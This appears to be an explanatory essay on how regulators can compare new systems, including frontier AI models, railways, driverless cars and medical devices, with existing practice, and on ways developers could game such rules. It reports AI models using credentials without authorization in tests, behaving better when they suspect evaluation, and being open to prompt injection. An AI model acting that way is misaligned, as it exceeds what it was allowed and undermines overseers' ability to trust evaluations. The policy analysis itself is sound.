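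A company can also compare a new model with its own earlier ones. Developers call a model *aligned* if it reliably does what its developers and users intend and doesn't pursue other goals. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

Anthropic explained this by comparing models to mountain guides. A skilled and careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more capable model more work, more access and less supervision, so its rarer mistakes can do more damage.

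Exposure, meaning the number of tasks a model performs, explains much of this. If a model commits *r* harmful acts per million tasks and performs *n* million tasks, the total is *r* × *n*. Suppose an old model commits 10 harmful acts per million tasks and performs 1 million tasks a year, for a total of 10. The new model commits 2 per million, an 80 percent improvement, but it is so useful that people give it 20 million tasks a year, which raises the total to 40. To keep the total at 10, the company would have to limit the new model to 5 million tasks a year or reduce its rate to 0.5 per million.

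Whether 40 harmful acts are worse than 10 depends on who would otherwise have done the other 19 million tasks, just as the comparison for driverless taxis depends on what they replace. If nobody would have done them, the new model adds 30 harmful acts, and the benefits of the extra work have to justify them. If people would have done them and caused 3 comparable harms per million tasks, the old total was 67 (10 from the old model and 57 from people), and the new model reduces it to 40. The new model reduces total harm if people would have caused more than about 1.6 harms per million tasks.

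Harmful acts also differ in severity. A model that can only draft emails may insult a customer, whereas one that can change a company's code may destroy its records. If each of the new model's 40 acts did five times as much damage as one of the old model's, together they would do as much harm as 200 of the old model's acts.

The relevant risk for an irreversible disaster is the chance that it happens at all. If the chance is *p* for each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small. In that case, cutting *p* to a fifth and multiplying *N* by 20 makes a disaster about four times as likely, even though the model is safer at each task.

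### Three standards for Mythos 5.2

A test from November 2026 shows that how safe a model appears depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files without authorization in a deliberately weakened test environment. Help Net Security reported that month that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

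A zero threshold would reject Mythos 5.2. If the rule applied only to new models, as the Delaney Clause in practice applied to new pesticides, Mythos 5 could stay in use even though its violation rate is more than twelve times as high. If it applied to every model, Anthropic would have to withdraw all three. No test could prove that a model meets a zero threshold, since 1,000 scenarios without a violation would only rule out a rate above about 0.3 percent.

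A relative standard that used Mythos 5 as the baseline would easily accept Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5 did so badly that a model with a rate of 20 percent would also have passed. Mythos 5.2 was about level with Opus 5.5, and the difference of 0.2 percentage points could easily be chance. Opus 5.5 is the more useful baseline because it shows what Anthropic could already achieve.

A cap on total harm would depend on how much people use the model. If the test reflected real behavior and every violation did equal damage, Mythos 5.2 could do about 12.6 times as much work as Mythos 5 before causing more total harm. But the test used scenarios chosen to reveal the behavior, so multiplying 3.1 percent by the number of ordinary tasks would not give a forecast, and a cap would need rates from actual use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of its models' internal use, although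 this counts only the violations it detects.

All three standards share a further weakness, which is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The August risk report had already listed as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If Mythos 5.2 did behave better for this reason, the true improvement over Mythos 5 may be smaller than it appears. The fall from 39 percent to 3 is large enough to remain good evidence of progress, but the test is weaker evidence about the remaining 3 percent.

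For ordinary mistakes that people can find and reverse, it seems adequate to compare a model with a good earlier one and track the total number of mistakes. Requiring zero mistakes would keep worse models in use and give up a great deal of useful work. For acts that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, the total number of acts matters most, so a falling rate isn't enough to justify unlimited growth in use.

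### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers get around the collective action problem by adopting common capability limits for their models. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, because OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI.

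This is an absolute threshold at any given moment, but every developer would observe it. If they all stop at the same threshold, none falls behind the others by stopping, which answers Anthropic's main objection to promising restraint unilaterally. It is difficult to decide where the threshold is and who has reached it.

Pachocki suggested relying partly on *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. A lower loss means better prediction. They measure the loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing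 code.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of December 4, welcomed the idea, published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them and gives figures that illustrate the first, which is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning:

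| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers from going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

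The second drawback is that a company can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. A single numerical limit would therefore mean different things at different companies.

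These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which combined loss with other measurements. According to oaoage, Anthropic's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Monitoring evasion and research speedup are more directly related to the danger than any measure of text prediction, since a model that can't evade monitoring is easier to stop when something goes wrong.

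In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on OpenAI's article, Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to pass the next limit, but less fair if someone outside the company could refuse to allow it. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded outside evaluators with employee-like access, and to set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

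Such evaluators could compare companies without passing one company's secrets to another. But they would need to be free to report their findings, at least to a regulator. A month before Kaplan offered to share data, Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup is one of the three things Anthropic now proposes to measure.

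## Writing requirements that admit better systems without letting standards slip

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's proposal both combine absolute thresholds with comparisons between companies. How well such a combination works depends on facts that differ a good deal from case to case:

| Case | What continues after a rejection | Who bears the remaining harm | Reversible? | Can the baseline move? | Does use grow? |
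|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosetyl Al on hops | A fungicide with at least 1,000 times the estimated cancer risk | Consumers | No | Barely, in decades | Little |
| Cancer screening software | Radiologists who miss more cancers | Mostly patients in group B | Often not | Yes, with each update | As far as follow-up scans allow |
| New Orleans council map | A map under which Black voters elected nobody | Black voters | Partly, at the next redrawing | Yes, but only upward | No |
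| Upstart's loans | Lenders that rely on credit scores | Rejected applicants, disproportionately Black | Mostly | Yes, with each update | Yes |
| Berkeley's lectures | No public lectures | Deaf and blind viewers | Yes, unless the university deletes them | Yes, as captioning software improves | Little |
| Waymo's taxis | Human drivers | Everyone on the road | Not deaths or serious injuries | Yes, with each update | Yes |
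| Eye screening by IDx-DR | An eye doctor's examination, or often none | Patients whose disease it misses | Often not | Not under a fixed target | Yes, to people who had no examination |
| Hip implants | Earlier implants | Patients | Only by another operation | Yes, along a chain of predicates | Somewhat |
| Therapy chatbots | A therapist, a waiting list or a general chatbot | Users, above all in a crisis | Not a suicide | Yes, with each update | Yes, quickly |
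| Frontier models | Earlier and competing models | Everyone, including people who don't use them | Not a catastrophe | Yes, with each release | Yes, quickly |

Absolute thresholds did the most harm where they kept out a system much better than the practice that continued. Hops are the clearest example, and bans on therapy chatbots may similarly harm people who have no other source of help. Thresholds worked better where a fix was readily available. The maker of permethrin won approval by proposing a longer wait before harvest, and IDx-DR met its target.

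Relative standards failed for other reasons. The baseline for hip implants could move downward, and the one in Bossier Parish was already at zero. With frontier models, the worst harm is irreversible, the baseline changes with every release and use is growing fast, so a company could pass every comparison with its last model while total risk kept rising. A good requirement therefore needs a comparison that lets better systems in and some fixed limits that keep the comparison from drifting.

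### Globally at least as good

European rail engineers have a rule of this kind called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". French law uses a similar term, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), for trams and metros. A new system, or a changed part of an old one, must be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and everyone else as comparable systems already running.

*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French agency that oversees these systems, explains how much freedom the word "overall" gives a builder. A builder can make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a stronger part elsewhere, or with stricter maintenance. But fewer accidents that injure one person at a time, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, can't make up for a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires, which can injure many people at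 once.

The builder also gets no credit for replacing car trips. Suppose that car travel kills 5 people per billion kilometers and existing trams kill 0.5. A new tram that killed 2 would save lives if its passengers used to drive, even though it would be four times as dangerous as other trams. STRMTG excludes this argument because accepting it would inevitably make future systems less safe. But a town that can't afford the safer tram may build none, and its residents will go on driving. The exclusion makes sense as long as towns can usually afford to match the safety of the trams that others already run.

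GAME also avoids the main fault of the hip implant rules. A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety fault. The builder must address or justify every difference between the standards the reference system was built to and today's. Proving that each part is safe isn't enough, because the parts must also work safely together. That requirement would have mattered for a hip implant whose cup resembled one earlier device's and whose ball resembled another's.

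France now applies the rule to driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods on set routes or in set zones, as STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) describes. Where no comparable system exists, the builder can carry out a separate safety study. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to use police crash records to derive numerical targets for such a study, such as a maximum number of fatal collisions per kilometer. The reference is a competent and careful driver, much as in Britain, and that driver is a professional if the vehicle provides a transport service. The builder then adds a safety margin because the technology is new and the public expects a lot of it.

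People disagree about how large such a margin should be. In June 2026 the US advocacy group Families for Safe Streets proposed that driverless cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial release, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*. Waymo's record is about 19 times better than human drivers' for crashes that cause death or serious injury, but only five to six times better for all injury crashes. A tenfold rule that counted all injury crashes would keep off the road a service that prevents four out of five of them.

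### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in its guidance on major industrial hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks are unacceptable in one region and broadly acceptable in another. In the region between them, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea of a tolerable limit came from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the head of the inquiry, Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could give their opinions.

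The upper limit is usually a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a business must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year, or one death every 50 years. A valve that halves the risk would prevent one death every 100 years. The factory has to install the valve if it costs £10,000, but not if it costs £100 million.

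This duty covers both old and new practices, which is an advantage over the Delaney Clause. In the two-group example, an upper limit of 10 harms per 1,000 would rule out the status quo and admit the new system. The developer would then have to keep reducing group B's 9 harms as long as the cost was reasonable.

ALARP works less well when nobody can foresee what might go wrong, because HSE expects a business to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm to its own employees, other workers and the local community. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

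### A baseline of people and machines together

GAME and ALARP apply before an accident happens. In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a test for courts deciding afterwards whether a company should pay for an injury its AI caused. Under this test, an algorithm is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all the people and machines doing the same activity. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with people sets too low a bar, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. The combined rate is available from the start and gets stricter as better algorithms spread.

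Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles, and one company's cars do half of all driving and cause 1 per million miles. The combined rate is 2.5. Measured against that rate, a second company whose cars cause 3 would be negligent, even though its cars are safer than human drivers.

Diamantis expects the test to encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those, but this holds only if a new algorithm replaces an average mix of people and machines. The test discourages the second company's cars even if they replace human drivers and so prevent one injury per million miles. The same cars would add two injuries per million miles if they replaced the first company's cars.

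The test also puts less pressure on a market leader than it seems to. If an algorithm does a share *w* of the activity and causes injuries at a rate *r*, while everyone else causes them at a rate *o*, the combined rate is

*wr* + (1 − *w*)*o*.

The algorithm's rate exceeds this figure only when *r* is greater than *o*, so the test effectively compares each algorithm with everyone else. If the first company competes only with human drivers, it could let its rate rise from 1 to 3.9 without being negligent.

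Liability also changes abruptly at the baseline. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a company whose car malfunctions and kills someone would owe nothing if its cars cause fewer accidents than the baseline. The victim's family would then need compensation from another source, such as a public fund. Still, a liability rule has an advantage over an approval threshold because it doesn't keep anything off the market. A company that misjudges the baseline can keep operating and pay for the injuries.

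### Six ways to compare machines with people

An injury rate is only one basis for comparison. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, proposes six:

1. current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
2. how many people each can serve;
3. how well anyone can explain their decisions;
4. how easily anyone can trace and detect their failures;
5. how much each is likely to learn and improve;
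6. who is liable when something goes wrong.

Lobel, a law professor, argues that debates about AI usually consider its failures in absolute terms and so hold it to a double standard. Lobel wants the law to require machines where they clearly do better, and cites a precedent from aviation. Planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they use autopilot.

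The list is a good corrective, but some of the advantages it names can also be dangers. Serving more people can increase total harm, and an update that improves every car in a fleet can also give them all the same fault, as Waymo's did with school buses. The list also leaves out who bears the harm. Lobel is too quick to infer from human error that machines are better, citing a federal figure that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. That figure doesn't measure how many of those crashes a machine would have avoided, or how many new ones it would cause.

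### When nobody measured the old practice

All these comparisons require a record of how well the old practice worked, and often there isn't one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why evaluators may lack the *ground truth*, the correct answers used to score decisions. It may be unknowable, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail and nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. It may take years to appear, cost too much to establish, or stay hidden because an organization doesn't want anyone to measure its staff's performance.

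MARIA is a method for estimating marginal risk without ground truth. Evaluators give the old and new systems the same cases and compare them in up to three ways. *Predictability* is whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. *Capability* includes benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. *Interaction dominance* is how well each system does in games against the other, such as trying to change each other's answers. Evaluators rate one system above another only if it is no worse on any dimension they chose and better on at least one. If the results conflict, they record the systems as incomparable and specify which further tests might resolve the conflict.

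Chen and colleagues tried the first half of the method on an organization that reviews applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ too much, for example by more than a point. The researchers tested replacing one of the two with a language model. People and AI both scored consistently, but at different levels, and the AI generally agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Using the AI saved time but may have favored large vendors. It also exposed the process to *prompt injection*, in which an applicant hides instructions to the AI in a document.

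These measures can mislead because a model can be consistent without being accurate. A model that gave every application a 3 would be perfectly consistent, and it would trigger a third review only when the human reviewer's total was below 2 or above 4. Agreement with people is also a poor measure if the people are biased, since the AI then scores well by sharing their bias. The case study also assumed that the human process carried a tolerable risk, which excludes cases where the status quo is bad. It further assumed that the AI brought no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, but the evaluation should test for such risks, and prompt injection is one of them.

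*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a reusable pattern for safety cases. Four of its authors also worked on MARIA. A safety case in their format has a claim, such as "the AI reviewer is no riskier than the person it replaces", evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two. Writing the argument down makes it easier to notice a gap, such as inferring that a system is safe because it is consistent. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that inferring safety from a comparison with an uncertified baseline is a weaker argument than a traditional engineering case. They also warn that the system's owner may not control an outside supplier's updates to the underlying model. A comparison made in March may then describe a model that is no longer in use by June.

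To find out whether a person or an AI is more accurate at yes-or-no decisions, experts need to check only the cases where the two disagree, because when they agree they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose they decide the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 100. If experts find that the AI was right in 60 of those and the person in 40, the AI made 20 fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues give the example of three experts who each spend five hours on a case. At that rate, checking the disagreements takes 1,500 hours, compared with 15,000 for all 1,000 cases.

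The other 900 cases still matter for an absolute limit, because the person and the AI could both be wrong in 10 of them or in 300. A regulator who wants to cap total harm has to check a random sample of those too.

### A model requirement

A regulator could combine these ideas in a requirement with six clauses, adjusting the dates and percentages to the case:

1. The system causes harm at a lower rate than the practice in use on January 1, 2027. Every later version faces the same comparison, with the same date.
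2. No listed group, whether of users or bystanders, suffers a higher rate of harm than the same group did under the old practice.
3. Total yearly harm from the system, plus any from the old practice where it continues, is no higher than the total on that date. The regulator may raise this cap only by the amount of comparable harm that the system's new users were suffering without it, as measured by someone other than the developer.
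4. The yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe, at the approved level of use, stays below a fixed limit. Systems already in use must meet the same limit.
5. The old practice ends within two years wherever the new system replaces it, except for people who do worse with the new system.
6. Approval lasts three years. To renew it, the developer must show that the rate of harm has fallen by at least 10 percent, or that no further reduction is reasonably practicable.

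The fixed date in clause 1 prevents baseline drift and gives someone a reason to measure the old practice while it still exists. But a baseline from 2027 will become easy to beat as technology improves, so the requirement also needs clause 6.

Clause 2 limits approval to improvements that make no listed group worse off. This rules out leveling down and any system that protects its users by shifting the danger to their neighbors. Unlike minimum rate constraints, the clause never blocks a system for missing a level that the old practice also missed.

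Clause 3 covers systems that have a lower rate of harm but cause more harm in total because many more people use them. Its exception is a compromise with the French tram rule. It gives credit for helping people who had no service, because otherwise the cap could stop IDx-DR from reaching patients who never see an eye doctor. The credit is limited because a developer could otherwise justify almost any system by pointing to people in a desperate situation. It can raise the cap but can't excuse a higher rate of harm.

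Clause 4 prevents a developer from trading a greater chance of disaster for fewer everyday injuries, as GAME does for derailments. It covers systems already in use because limiting only new ones could keep a more dangerous predecessor in use. The regulator also has to divide one limit among all developers, because their small risks add up. For frontier AI, this clause would depend heavily on judgment. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about its risks, so a regulator would have to examine a safety case rather than just check a number.

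Clause 5 makes sure the improvement happens, because a safer product does little good if everyone keeps using the riskier one. The two years give hidden faults time to appear while people still know how to do the work the old way. The exception matters for patients whose eye doctor also checks for glaucoma, which IDx-DR doesn't do.

Clause 6 resembles the Title IX route under which a college complies only while it keeps adding women's teams. Under the reasonably practicable test, a system that is already about as good as anyone can make it does not have to keep improving. If a system's approval lapses, the practice it replaced may no longer exist, so the regulator should close the system to new users and move existing ones to the safest alternative before shutting it down.

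### Testing it on the two groups

The status quo in the two-group example harms 20 of 2,000 people a year, so the cap is 20. The new system harms 3 per 1,000 in group A and 9 per 1,000 in group B.

| Version | People served each year | Total harm | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system replaces the old practice | 2,000 | 12 | 20 | Passes |
| Leveled-down version, 9 per 1,000 in each group | 2,000 | 18 | 20 | Fails, because A is worse off |
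| New system finds 2,000 new users and the old practice keeps its own | 4,000 | 32 | 20 | Fails |
| Five times the exposure, no evidence about new users | 10,000 | 60 | 20 | Fails |
| Five times the exposure, new users previously harmed at the old rates | 10,000 | 60 | 100 | Passes |

Without evidence about new users, the developer could still serve about 3,300 people before reaching the cap. To serve all 10,000, it would need independent evidence that the 8,000 new users were suffering at least 40 comparable harms a year without the system.

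The limit on catastrophe does not allow this adjustment. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million per year, and the system's chance of causing a catastrophe is 4 in a million when it serves 2,000 people. If it serves 10,000 people at the same risk per user, the chance rises to about 20 in a million. The expanded service then exceeds the limit, even if the new users badly need it and the system has not changed.

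Renewal is difficult for a service this small. A 10 percent reduction would lower harms from 12 a year to 10.8, which nobody could distinguish from luck within three years. As with fatal crashes, confirming a drop of that size requires about 270 expected harms, which would take more than 22 years at this rate and four and a half years even with 10,000 users. The regulator would therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses or errors in standard tests, and check that they rise and fall with real harm.

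### What it would still get wrong

The requirement would exclude some good systems because their benefits are hard to prove. If 12 people in group B suffer harm one year and 9 the next, the drop could easily be chance. Even if 6,300 people from group B tried each system, a real improvement of that size would reach 95 percent confidence only about half the time. A regulator could provisionally approve such a system for a limited number of users, at the risk of exposing them to one that turns out to be worse.

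It would also reject a driverless car that prevented hundreds of injuries but caused two more among motorcyclists, if the regulator had listed motorcyclists as a group. Some people would call that the right result, since the motorcyclists never agreed to the exchange, but many more people would be injured as a result. The limit on catastrophe could block a relatively careful company's model while a more dangerous one remained available from a country outside the regulator's reach. Because the cap counts harms but not benefits, it could stop a popular service from growing even when its users consider the risk well worth taking.

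The requirement would let other systems in too easily. One that harmed 7 and 11 per 1,000 would pass even if its developer could have reached 3 and 9 with little effort, and the regulator could do nothing about it until the first renewal. Requiring every reasonably practicable improvement before approval would fix this, but would delay better systems while the developer and regulator argued about what was practicable. The requirement would also miss faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, and harm to any group the regulator hadn't thought to list.

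A developer that also runs the old service could game the rule by cutting staff before the baseline date to make the new system look better. The regulator can guard against this by setting the baseline as an average of several earlier years. A company could also split one product into several that each stay under the cap, much as Justice Marshall feared a city might submit its election districts a few at a time. To prevent this, the cap should cover all the products together.

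Choosing easy cases is harder to spot. Suppose staff handle 1,000 cases and harm 12 people, 2 in the 900 ordinary cases and 10 in the 100 difficult ones. A new system then takes over only the ordinary cases and harms 4 people. This doubles the harm in ordinary cases and, if staff still harm 10 people in the difficult ones, raises the total from 12 to 14. Yet the system's rate is about 4.4 per 1,000, which looks like a large improvement on the staff's original 12 per 1,000. To catch this, the regulator has to count harm to everyone who comes for the service, no matter who or what handles the case.

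The renewal clause also gives developers a reason to delay improvements. A developer that already knows how to reduce harm by 27 percent could release the improvement over up to nine years, in three steps of 10 percent, one before each renewal. Published results would show steady progress throughout. An inspector could discover the delay only by seeing the developer's unreleased versions, which would require roughly the employee-like access that Amodei wants outside evaluators to have.
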